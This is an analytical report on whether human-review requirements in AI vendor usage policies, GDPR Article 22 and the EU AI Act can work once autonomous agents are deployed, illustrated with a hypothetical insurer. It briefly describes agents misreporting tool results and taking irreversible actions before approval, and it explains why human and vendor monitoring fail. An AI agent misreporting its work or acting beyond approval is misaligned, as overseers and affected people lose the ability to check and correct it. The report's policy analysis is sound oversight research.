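# Whether human-in-the-loop rules can survive AI agents that act on their own

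## What human-in-the-loop rules are and why agents strain them

A human-in-the-loop rule requires a person to approve what an automated system proposes before it takes effect. Legislatures and industry regulators write such rules, and AI companies include them in their usage policies (the contract terms that restrict how customers use a model). The rules mostly cover consequential decisions, meaning those that materially affect a person's health, money, work, housing, education, legal position or access to services. For example, if a bank uses software to score loan applications, such a rule would require a loan officer to approve any refusal based on a low score.

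A human-in-the-loop rule suits a system that produces one answer and stops. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, email, code or payment accounts, and much of its appeal to buyers is that nobody has to watch it work. Lawyers, engineers and AI companies disagree about whether the rule can survive the shift to agents, partly because they mean different things by "approval".

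### What the person is there to do

The phrase "human in the loop" is older than AI agents and has had several meanings. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three fields. In aviation the human was there to prevent unintended harm, in autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to give feedback from which a model could learn. Their own definition covers all three, so even someone who only labels data counts as in the loop. A rule about consequential decisions needs a narrower definition, closer to the weapons usage, under which nothing takes effect until a person has approved it. A human on the loop watches the system and can intervene, but the system acts by itself, so its work continues when that person is away instead of waiting for approval.

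A reviewer can approve a hundred cases without opening one, a practice known as rubber-stamping. Defenders of these rules want meaningful review, by someone with the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome. How much of each the reviewer needs depends on why the person is there, and there are at least three possible reasons.

Most writing on AI oversight assumes that the person is there to catch errors, such as a system confusing two patients or misreading a date. An advantage of this purpose is that researchers can measure how well reviewers serve it by planting mistakes and counting how many they find. It is also the purpose that evidence can most easily undermine, because the argument for having reviewers weakens if they find few mistakes or if software finds more.

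A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for an operation may also want a person to consider the case and listen to whatever the form had no box for. This wish is not only about accuracy, since the patient can object to a refusal that no person looked at even if it was correct. Unlike error-checking, a hearing requires a way for the patient to communicate with the reviewer. A reviewer who sees only the file and the system's draft may catch a wrong date but has not heard from the patient.

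The third benefit is answerability. If a named person approved the decision, an employer, a regulator or a court knows whom to ask first and can make that person explain it. Answerability can exist without either of the other benefits. A doctor who signs a thousand letters unread is answerable for all of them but has helped none of the patients (and it may be unfair to hold her to account for work she had no time to check). So an experiment showing that reviewers miss most errors weakens one justification for the rule, but leaves the wish for a hearing and the need for someone to answer largely unaffected.

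### How an agent differs from a chatbot

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy statement from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the chatbots of a couple of years ago as "simple question-and-answer machines". Such a chatbot only returns text, so nothing happens in the world until the reader acts on its answer. This keeps a human in the loop whether or not a rule requires one. Even if the answer is bad, the reader is the one who acts on it.

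A user gives an agent a goal in ordinary language. The agent's model drafts a plan and then makes a tool call, a structured request for the surrounding software to do something, such as open a file, search a site or send an email. The software returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. The cycle repeats until the model treats the goal as met and reports the result to the user. Nobody writes out the steps beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this flexibility makes oversight during the run necessary, since no tester can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take.

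It also makes that oversight hard. The person watching has to follow the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks, the details it passes to them and its changes of plan, all of which arrive faster than anyone can read them properly. An agent may also call a real tool with the wrong details, or misreport what the tool returned. Every later step then builds on that mistake, and the final report can still read well.

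Many of an agent's steps look too small to be worth anyone's attention. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), which announces a product for automating such steps quickly and cheaply, gives the examples of classifying an input, routing a request and choosing the next action. Each is simple on its own, but routing a request to the wrong queue can determine what happens to it, and someone who reads only the final output may never learn that a choice was made.

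Timing matters as much as volume. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of what agents can and cannot yet do, points out that if an agent asks only after taking an irreversible step, the person has been notified but has had no control. Chatbots don't create this problem, but an agent with access to an email account can take such a step in a second.

### An insurer with a thousand requests a day

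A hypothetical health insurer receives 1,000 requests a day for prior authorisation, its approval of a treatment before the patient has it. The insurer gives the work to an agent, which reads the patient's records for each request, applies the insurer's coverage criteria, drafts the decision and sends the letter.

Suppose a doctor requests a scan of a patient's knee, and the insurer's criteria allow it only after six weeks of physiotherapy. The agent searches the record and finds four weeks of sessions, but misses a scanned letter from a second clinic that records the other two. It applies the criterion correctly to the wrong facts, then drafts a clear and courteous refusal and sends it. If the insurer had been using a chatbot, an employee would have had to gather the records, read the chatbot's answer and write to the patient. She might also have missed the letter, but she would have had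 several chances to find it.

The insurer can require human review at different points, and the staff time needed varies widely. If each request takes 20 tool calls and an employee must approve every call, staff will have 20,000 approvals to give each day. At five seconds each, that is about 28 hours of clicking, and five seconds is too short to check anything in a medical record. If a clinician instead spends ten minutes reviewing each drafted outcome before the letter goes out, the insurer needs about 167 hours of review a day, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. With one-minute reviews, two people could almost keep up, but in that time a reviewer will read the agent's summary of the record, which omits the scanned letter because the agent never found it.

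These figures are made up, but the trade-off is not specific to them. The insurer bought the agent to save staff time, and most of the time it saves is time that review would take.

### Two kinds of approval

People on both sides of the debate tend to say "human approval" for two activities that have little in common beyond the button.

One is a user's answer to a permission prompt, in which an agent asks for approval before taking a particular action. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, by default asks before writing any file or running any command. Consumer agents ask for similar approval when money is involved. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can shop for their users, and subscribers in the United States approve the purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. OpenAI's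 *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The agent notices, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. In all these cases the person who approves also set the goal and needs no qualification except knowing what she wants. She usually owns the account and bears most of the loss if something goes wrong.

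The other activity is a qualified person's review of a decision about someone else. The clinician at the insurer did not set the patient's goal, and she loses nothing if he goes without a scan he was entitled to. The patient bears that loss but is never asked to approve the decision. To review it, the clinician needs medical knowledge, access to the full record and the authority to overrule the draft.

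Authorising an action can easily be passed off as reviewing the decision behind it, even by accident. Suppose the insurer's software shows a clerk "Send letter?" and he clicks yes. He has authorised the letter on the insurer's behalf, but he has not reviewed whether the patient should have the scan. He could not have done so, because he has no medical training and does not have the patient's record in front of him. The insurer could still truthfully report that a human approved every letter. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes that evaluations of oversight should measure whether people detect problems and how well they intervene, not merely whether an approval button exists.

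The opposite confusion also occurs. Much of the recent complaint about approvals comes from programmers who answer permission prompts all day, and a nurse who reviews forty files won't necessarily behave as they do. Mitchell and colleagues write mainly about users who are also the overseers, so their conclusions fit the programmer better than the nurse. Their recommendation that the overseer should not benefit when the output is approved shows how different the two situations are. The user of a shopping agent can never meet that condition, because the agent is working for her, while an insurer's reviewer can meet it only in part, because her employer saves money on each refusal.

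### Where the strain comes from

The main problem with permission prompts is that there are too many of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, produced by more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, says that as agents carry out longer chains of action "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action". It proposes that humans instead decide only at defined points, which deployers would choose by the risk and reversibility of the action. It also reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in submissions to the US government. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many permission prompts. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for how to build software around agents, also warns that very frequent or hurried requests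 can make people's reviews worse as well as take up their time.

The Singapore document cites Anthropic's measurements of its own agents in use, which suggest that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to keep supervising, but move from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed ("on the loop"). That may be sensible for a programmer who can see her code changing and undo the change. It helps the insurer's patient less, because the letter may be in the post before anyone thinks to interrupt.

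Review of decisions about other people has a different weakness. The clinician who reads one draft per patient has far fewer approvals to give, but each draft already contains an answer, and automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong) may lead her to accept it. Reviewers may also lose skill over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less practice its human operator gets, so the operator is least ready when the system fails. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's studies, many of them of chatbots or older automation, and the extension to agents is partly inference. At the insurer, a clinician who spends two years approving drafts instead of working cases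 up from the record could lose the skill she would need to find the missing letter.

### Dots, Muse and the vendors' position

Until recently this mattered mainly to software firms, but in the autumn of 2026 agents became a mass-market product. Meta released its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September. Muse can browse the web, send email and book travel, and *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (ABC News, 2026) adds that it can phone customer service for the user. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports from the company's earnings call that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up by 21 October. A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of more than $200.

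*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched Dots later in September for subscribers paying $100 a month and extended them to its $20 plan on 2 December. A Dot can browse, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. OpenAI has also switched Dots on by default for its large corporate customers. Many office workers therefore now have access to an agent that could read a file, draft a letter and send it, though this doesn't show that insurers are handing coverage decisions to Dots.

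The companies' statements about such products appear to conflict. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), written for an earlier agent, tells users not to make automated decisions without human involvement in sensitive areas such as credit, employment, housing and insurance. OpenAI now advertises Dots as assistants that take on "ongoing responsibilities" and find ways to help before the user asks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that with the default permission prompts "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". It offers a mode in which an action classifier, an automated check that allows or blocks each action an agent proposes, answers most of the prompts instead of the user. A customer such as the insurer is therefore told both that a person must take part in coverage decisions and that the advantage of an agent is that a person can leave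 it to work alone.

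## What AI companies forbid and what they sell

OpenAI and Anthropic both rewrote their usage policies in the autumn of 2026, just as agents were reaching a mass market. Anthropic published its new policy on 8 October, effective 12 November, and OpenAI followed on 21 October, effective 20 November. Both companies still require human review where the stakes are high. OpenAI's rule now covers the steps an agent takes as well as the decisions it makes, but leaves the review almost undefined. Anthropic's rule covers recommendations about individuals in eleven areas, describes the reviewer in some detail, and exempts certain decisions from review.

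### OpenAI's move from decisions to actions

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from 29 October of that year, prohibited customers from using the company's services for "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The rule was a single line in a list of prohibited uses, and it named thirteen areas, including housing, employment, credit, insurance, medicine and migration. OpenAI did not define "high-stakes" or "human review".

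OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) replaced "decisions" with "actions" and explained that actions include decisions, transactions, submissions and any other step that materially affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or "other consequential interests". The listed areas are almost the same as before, but "in areas such as" now introduces them, so the list is no longer closed.

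An agent can seriously damage someone's affairs without making anything that looks like a decision. It can submit a visa application with the wrong date, or move money out of the account they use to pay rent. Under the 2025 wording, a customer could have argued that filling in and sending a form was clerical work. The 2026 wording rules out that argument whenever the form matters enough to the person it concerns.

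OpenAI's human-review requirement also applies to people who use agents on their own behalf. If a subscriber's Dot files her insurance claim, that is a submission in a sensitive area, so a human must review it. The policy doesn't prohibit the subscriber from being that human. At the insurer, the same requirement covers an assessor judging a stranger's case. OpenAI sets no qualifications for either reviewer, and it doesn't specify when the review must happen or whether the reviewer must be able to change the result.

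A separate rule in the 2025 text barred providing tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The law firm Baker Donelson noted in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that the tools would work as before, so users could still ask ChatGPT legal and medical questions. But the rule's wording did not distinguish between asking for advice and selling it. The 2026 text applies the rule to people who build or offer tools that advise others, so it does not cover users' own questions.

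In its July 2025 guidelines for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI asks only for "human involvement", a weaker phrase that might cover a user who just sets the goal. The guidelines' list of sensitive domains omits medicine and law, although OpenAI's general usage policies also apply to the agent. The guidelines are stricter about investing. Users may not automate stock trading or other investment transactions, and OpenAI mentions no exception for trades that a person has reviewed.

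OpenAI may also grant a particular partner an exception after considering the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. An insurer could in principle negotiate an exemption from the review rule. OpenAI's only example is national security, intelligence and law enforcement work, where it still requires human judgment over high-stakes decisions.

### Anthropic's rule from 2023 to 2026

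Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned businesses from using Claude for automated decisions about credit, employment and housing, but did not mention insurance. It required human review only for legal, medical and financial advice to consumers, which a qualified professional had to check before it went out.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) dropped those bans. It listed credit, employment and housing decisions, along with insurance coverage, among seven high-risk categories. Customers could use Claude in all of them if a qualified professional in the field reviewed each decision about an individual before it became final. The change may be smaller than it looks, because a decision that a professional reviews is arguably not "automated", and the 2023 text didn't say whether it was.

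Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) then said that the requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses. That line is hard to draw when a company ranks job applicants with Claude, because only its recruiters see the ranking, yet the ranking determines who gets an interview. The clause, which the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas reproduces in *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, still covered "subjective decision-making directly affecting individuals or consumers". An employer who read only the announcement could have concluded that it didn't need a reviewer, even though the clause appeared to require one.

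The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* in force since November 2026 no longer has the consumer-facing test. The requirements now apply to anyone who uses Claude to make what the company calls a High-risk AI Recommendation. These recommendations include screening or ranking job candidates, regardless of who sees the result.

In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic describes most of the revisions as clarifications and says it added examples because Claude "has taken on longer, more independent work". Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a guide for German product teams, reports that the company considers the high-risk duties unchanged. But some of these duties are plainly stricter than in the 2024 text, and others are lighter. Cornelißen also warns that a client or a company's own lawyers can now hold a team to written requirements that used to be implicit.

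### The reviewer and the review

In 2024 Anthropic required the reviewer to be a "qualified professional in that field". It now requires a qualified person, meaning someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output. The reviewer needs a licence only where the law demands one for the underlying activity. An experienced claims handler with no professional title could review a payout for a dented car. An insurer would need a doctor to review the refusal of a knee scan only if the law where it operates required one.

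The review requirement has become more demanding. The person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation, with authority to change it, before anyone delivers it as advice or uses it to implement a decision. Checking a sample of letters the following week would not comply. A meaningful review needs competence, authority, information and time, but the text names only the first two. The others are required only if "meaningfully" implies them, and Anthropic does not define the word. An insurer that gave its nurses one minute per case and only the agent's summary to read could claim to have complied, and Anthropic would have to argue that the review was not meaningful.

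The 2023 and 2024 texts also made the customer's business responsible for the accuracy of what it sent out, but under the current text the qualified person "remains responsible". A nurse at the insurer has no contract with Anthropic, so the new wording can hardly create a duty that she owes to Anthropic. It could, however, give her employer a reason to blame her for a bad refusal, which would be unfair if the employer had set her a target of sixty files an hour.

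The customer must clearly tell anyone who receives the advice, or is the subject of the decision, that AI helped produce it, but need not name Claude. This helps a patient who wants to object, but Anthropic does not require the customer to give her a way to reach the reviewer. The policy provides for checking errors and holding someone accountable for the outcome, but not for giving her a chance to be heard, which she may care about most.

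### The eleven areas

Three of Anthropic's areas mainly concern advice. The legal area covers guidance on someone's rights or a specific legal matter, and drafting documents for that person to sign or file. The medical area covers diagnosis, changes to treatment and interpretation of an individual's symptoms or test results. The finance area covers tax advice and personal recommendations about specific investments.

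The other eight mainly concern decisions institutions make about people: credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits and services, and legal status and adjudication. Some entries are broader than their titles. Employment includes setting someone's shifts, and education includes grading an exam that determines admission or a licence, unless the exam is multiple choice. The insurance entry lists prior authorisation and medical necessity, so it clearly covers the hypothetical insurer.

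The list omits two kinds of use for opposite reasons. Automated news publishing was a high-risk category in 2024, but Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that it no longer is. Decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or sentence are absent because Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude for them, even with a human reviewer.

### Different rules for machines

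The 2026 policy also covers hardware that could hurt someone and acts on Claude's output without human approval. Anthropic lists six kinds of action: moving through spaces where people may be present, applying dangerous force, controlling hazardous energy or materials, acting on the human body, operating safety systems such as fire suppression, and running industrial processes.

A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, but nobody has to approve each of these actions. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Limits on things like speed, force or dose must be built into the equipment or into a controller that works independently of the model's output.

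For a robot arm that could break someone's wrist, Anthropic accepts a human on the loop, a looser form of control than it demands for a letter refusing a scan. This is probably because no one can approve every movement of an arm, and a cap on its force works even when the operator has stopped paying attention. It is hard to think of a similar cap for a refusal letter, since the harm lies in what the letter decides. Anthropic's requirements for such equipment don't apply if a qualified person reviews the commands before the equipment executes them, or if it is a household device whose worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience.

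### What needs no review

Anthropic excludes work that relates to a high-risk recommendation but isn't one, such as general information about how a treatment works, or internal research and summaries. Two exclusions matter particularly for agents. Claude may carry out a decision a person has already made, and it may apply a fixed rule or formula where it "exercises no judgment about the individual".

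The first of these makes an agent usable in a regulated office. Once a clinician has decided to refuse a scan, the agent can write the letter, send it and update the file without asking again. The fixed-rule exclusion is easier to misuse. An agent that compares a recorded date of birth with a pension age is applying a rule. Applying the insurer's six-week physiotherapy requirement takes a judgment about the patient, even though it looks like a similar rule, because the agent has to find the sessions in an untidy record and conclude that it has found them all.

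The largest exemption covers certain wholly favourable recommendations. Where the law permits, nobody has to review a recommendation to pay an insurance claim, to approve coverage or prior authorisation for care that a clinician has ordered, to admit someone to a healthcare programme, or to grant or continue a public benefit. Partial approvals, reduced amounts and approvals with conditions do not qualify. The 2024 policy had no such exemption.

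Loans, job offers, tenancies and university places are not on this list, so a bank that uses Claude to approve a mortgage still needs a reviewer. This seems sensible, because a job offer to one applicant usually means a rejection for another, and a loan can ruin the borrower.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

In 2025, the other large vendors' terms were shorter. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy barred automated decisions that materially harmed individual rights in high-risk fields, such as insurance, unless a human supervised them. Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct required appropriate human oversight of decisions with serious consequences for a person. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama, its family of downloadable models, did not generally require human review, but it prohibited unlicensed professional practice and discrimination in areas such as employment,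 credit and housing. That policy does not govern Meta's Muse agent, and all three companies may have changed their terms since.

| Company and date of terms | What triggers the rule | What the human must do | Who qualifies | Favourable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Actions with a material effect on a person in sensitive areas | Review (undefined) | Not specified | No exemption |
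| Anthropic, November 2026 | Recommendations about an individual in eleven areas | Review meaningfully beforehand, with authority to change the result | Someone with training or experience, licensed where the law requires | Exempt for some insurance, healthcare and benefits decisions |
| Google, 2025 | Automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in high-risk fields | Supervise | Not specified | Outside the rule |
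| Microsoft, 2025 | Decisions with serious consequences for a person | Exercise appropriate oversight | Not specified | No exemption |
| Meta (Llama), 2025 | Unlicensed professional practice; discrimination | No general review duty | Licence holders, for licensed work | Not applicable |

"Supervision" and "oversight" could both describe a human on the loop, so an insurer issuing a refusal might meet Google's or Microsoft's terms with an arrangement that Anthropic's terms would not allow.

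### The insurer's thousand requests

Suppose the insurer's agent recommends full approval for 800 of the day's 1,000 requests, partial approval for 50 and refusal for 150. Under Anthropic's policy, the 800 full approvals can go out unreviewed, provided that a clinician ordered the care and the law allows it. A partial approval, such as six sessions of physiotherapy when the doctor asked for twelve, needs the same review as a refusal, which leaves 200 cases to review. At ten minutes each, they take about 33 hours, or a day's work for just over four people, compared with 21 people if clinicians reviewed everything.

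The exemption gives the insurer a slight financial reason to approve, because an approval takes no clinician time and a refusal takes ten minutes. It also means that the agent decides which cases a person sees. The risk is limited in prior authorisation, since a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money and a doctor has already judged that the patient needs the care. The case with the missing physiotherapy letter goes to a clinician, who will find the letter only if she opens the record.

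OpenAI's policy does not exempt favorable decisions. Approving a scan affects someone's access to care as materially as refusing it, so on a plain reading all 1,000 cases need human review. But OpenAI does not define the review, and the insurer could decide that a minute per case is enough, which would take only about two people. The insurer could then claim to comply with OpenAI's broader rule using half the staff that Anthropic's narrower rule requires, and the patient with the missing letter would probably be worse off. If OpenAI insisted on ten-minute reviews, complying with its rule would cost far more than complying with Anthropic's.

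### Whether policy and product conflict

Taken literally, the policies and the products do not contradict each other. Many of the tasks people give agents, such as writing code or comparing prices, fall outside the sensitive areas, so Anthropic can let programmers switch off most permission prompts without breaking its own rules. A company can also sell a general tool and restrict some uses of it. The tension appears when an insurer uses the same agent, with the same access to files and email. The product does not have to change, but by accepting the terms the insurer has promised to have a person review the agent's refusals before they take effect.

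So the policies move the duty to the customer. Anthropic states explicitly that users are responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply, including in what those agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Cornelißen writes that a customer cannot excuse itself by saying the agent acted on its own initiative. Anthropic's terms for schools in the United States also make the customer responsible for judging where human review is appropriate. Baker Donelson read OpenAI's 2025 changes on professional advice as essentially an attempt to limit liability. The firm was discussing a different clause, but the review rule could serve the same purpose. If the insurer's agent wrongly refuses a scan and nobody checked, OpenAI can reply that it had prohibited making such decisions without human review.

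There are good reasons to put the duty on the customer. The insurer employs the clinicians, holds the records and knows which letters go to patients. OpenAI could not hire a nurse for every insurance company that uses its models.

Neither the insurer nor the vendor gains from a careful reviewer. The insurer saves money when reviews are short, and the vendor's product looks better the less human labour it needs. A vendor that wanted to enforce the rule could build it into the agent. For example, the software could hold every coverage refusal until the insurer's system supplied a named reviewer's approval. Anthropic's rules for machines come close to this. They call for stops and limits that work whatever the model does, though the customer still has to install them. For refusal letters, the policy relies on the customer's word that a person reviewed them.

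### How the companies enforce the rules

Both companies monitor how customers use their models, so they could notice prompts about prior authorisation and the refusals a model drafts. If the agent sends the letters itself, its tool calls might also show each letter going out two seconds after it was drafted, too soon for anyone to have read it.

Perhaps more often, the agent will leave its drafts in the insurer's own software, and staff will release them from there. The vendor then can't see the review, so it can't tell a clinician who spends ten minutes with the record from a clerk who approves fifty letters at a click. Cornelißen points out that customers who get Claude through Amazon or Google Cloud must follow the same policy, but Anthropic may have even less information about them because they use Claude through another company.

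A vendor can ask customers whether they are complying with its rules, and Anthropic's school terms oblige customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for this information, including how they use the service. The vendor would still be relying on the customer's own account. Neither company's usage policy requires customers to log their reviews, report an override rate (the share of recommendations that reviewers change) or let in an auditor. Without any of these, a vendor would struggle to tell whether reviewers are checking recommendations or simply approving them.

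Anthropic may sanction a customer by warning it or by throttling, limiting, suspending or terminating its access. Rijo points out that the company used to act if it learned of a violation and may now act if it suspects one. The lower threshold makes sense for a rule whose violations are so hard to observe, but a careful customer may find it hard to disprove a suspicion. OpenAI says violators may lose access or face other penalties, and it allows appeals. Neither policy compensates patients whose cases were not reviewed by a person.

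There appears to be no published case of either company sanctioning a customer for failing to review decisions. The misuse that Anthropic cites as background to its 2026 revision involved influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. Companies may settle such matters with a private warning. A suspension would seriously disrupt an insurer that runs 1,000 requests a day through one vendor, but the insurer has no public example to help it estimate that risk when it decides how many clinicians to hire.

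## What EU and UK law count as meaningful human review

If an insurer lets an AI agent refuse treatment without human review, the harshest sanction in an AI company's usage policy is to cut off the insurer's access. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions made by machines alone, lets a European data protection authority fine the insurer up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Act also requires that people be able to oversee certain systems while they run, but this part of the Act won't apply until December 2027. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but passed a looser rule on automated decisions in 2025.

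### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's preamble gives the example of software automatically refusing an online credit application. EU regulators also include decisions that affect someone's access to health services, so a refusal to pay for a scan almost certainly qualifies.

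Regulators have read Article 22 as a prohibition, and the EU Court of Justice took the same view in 2023. It therefore binds a company even if no one complains, although the word "right" suggests that somebody must object first.

A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Because all of this can happen after the decision, and only for people who ask, a company can comply with Article 22 without a human in the loop.

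A solely automated decision may use health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, so an insurer cannot rely on its contract with the patient alone.

### When a reviewer counts

A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve". The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection authorities, warned companies against "fabricating human involvement" in guidelines it revised in 2018. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, has endorsed them. Under the guidelines, oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data.

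The guidelines don't mention how long a review should take, but requiring reviewers to consider all the data implies a minimum. Under the guidelines, companies should also record the degree and stage of any human involvement in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing. A regulator can demand to see that assessment, whereas an AI company mostly has to rely on what its customer says about human involvement.

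Courts have been willing to examine whether a claimed human review was meaningful. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber pointed to staff who had reviewed the cases, but the court concluded that the staff's role in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

### SCHUFA and the score that decides

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the resulting scores to banks. After a bank refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. The agency described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

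In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected that argument (case C-634/21). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low. On those facts, Article 22 covered the score even though a loan officer had the formal power to approve the loan.

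The Court was worried that applicants would have nobody to hold to Article 22, because the bank that took the final step could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, denied having decided anything. This gap is smaller when a company runs the system itself, because it answers for both the recommendation and the letter. It is therefore less certain how far the ruling applies within a single company. The ruling applies more naturally to an insurer that buys coverage recommendations from an outside firm running the agent. If the insurer's staff follow nearly all of the recommendations, the outside firm may be making the decisions.

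If a system is usually right, a clinician who examines every file carefully will still agree with it nearly every time, so her record will look like rubber-stamping. The Court did not say what rate of agreement amounts to drawing strongly on a score, or whether careful review would change the answer. A company would need evidence of what its reviewers did, such as which documents they opened, because a low override rate could reflect either careful review or rubber-stamping.

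In a later case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough.

### The insurer under Article 22

Suppose first that the insurer's agent decides all 1,000 requests and sends the letters itself. The 150 refusals and 50 partial approvals clearly fall under Article 22. The 800 full approvals probably do too, since an approval also has legal effects and the article is not limited to unfavourable decisions. National law can permit automated approvals, however. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows automated decisions under an insurance contract when they grant the customer's request, much as Anthropic's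 policy exempts full approvals from review.

Elsewhere the insurer would probably need explicit consent, because the agent reads medical records. Consent has to be free, and a patient who would lose her cover by refusing has not given it freely. So the insurer would have to offer a human decision to anyone who declined the automated one.

It would also need staff to review the decisions that patients contest. If 20 of the 200 patients who got less than they asked for contested the result, ten-minute reviews would take about three hours and twenty minutes a day, compared with 33 hours to review all 200 beforehand. The time is saved by not reviewing decisions that patients don't contest, some of which will be wrong.

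For the patient with the knee injury, though, a hearing afterwards might work better than a review beforehand. She knows she went to a second clinic, so if the letter says the insurer found only four weeks of physiotherapy, she can correct the mistake in one phone call. A clinician working from the same file might miss the scanned page. But a hearing helps only if the letter gives the real reason and she is well enough to argue.

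Alternatively, the insurer could take its decisions outside Article 22 by involving clinicians in them. A clinician who spends ten minutes with the full record and can overrule the draft should be enough. One who spends a minute on the agent's summary probably isn't, because the summary may omit relevant data. If a clerk merely authorises the letters, the refusals would still count as solely automated.

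### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would list the conditions under which companies may take solely automated decisions, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that the contract exception can apply even if a human could have made the decision. At present, a critic of automated lending can argue that a machine's decision is never "necessary" for a loan contract if a bank employee could have made it.

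AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon a general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission argues that the change gives companies legal certainty, and the exceptions would stay. But the contract exception would become much easier to use, since a bank would no longer have to explain why its loan officers could not make the decision.

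Member states, negotiating in the Council, seem to have accepted part of the criticism. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft from May, again described Article 22 as a right. But its preamble kept the Commission's point about necessity, that a company may automate a decision even though a human could take it. Under the draft, a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

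None of this has become law. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament should settle its own in February. The two institutions can begin negotiating only after that. The outcome may matter less to a health insurer than to a bank, because an easier contract exception would not by itself lift the restriction on health data.

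### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the design of a system more than the handling of any one case. It applies to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, including those that help public authorities decide who receives healthcare. The first paragraph requires the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the second paragraph, this oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

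The third paragraph ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. More autonomy should therefore mean stronger oversight, though the Act doesn't say what form it must take. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place, or do both.

The fourth paragraph lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples in the table assume the insurer runs a public health scheme for a government, so the Act would cover its agent.

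| What Article 14 must enable the overseer to do | What this could mean for the insurer's agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems | She knows that it can miss scanned documents, and she can see if refusals double overnight |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Her training and her screen remind her that a fluent draft may rest on an incomplete search |
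| Interpret the output correctly | She can see which records the agent used and which it could not read |
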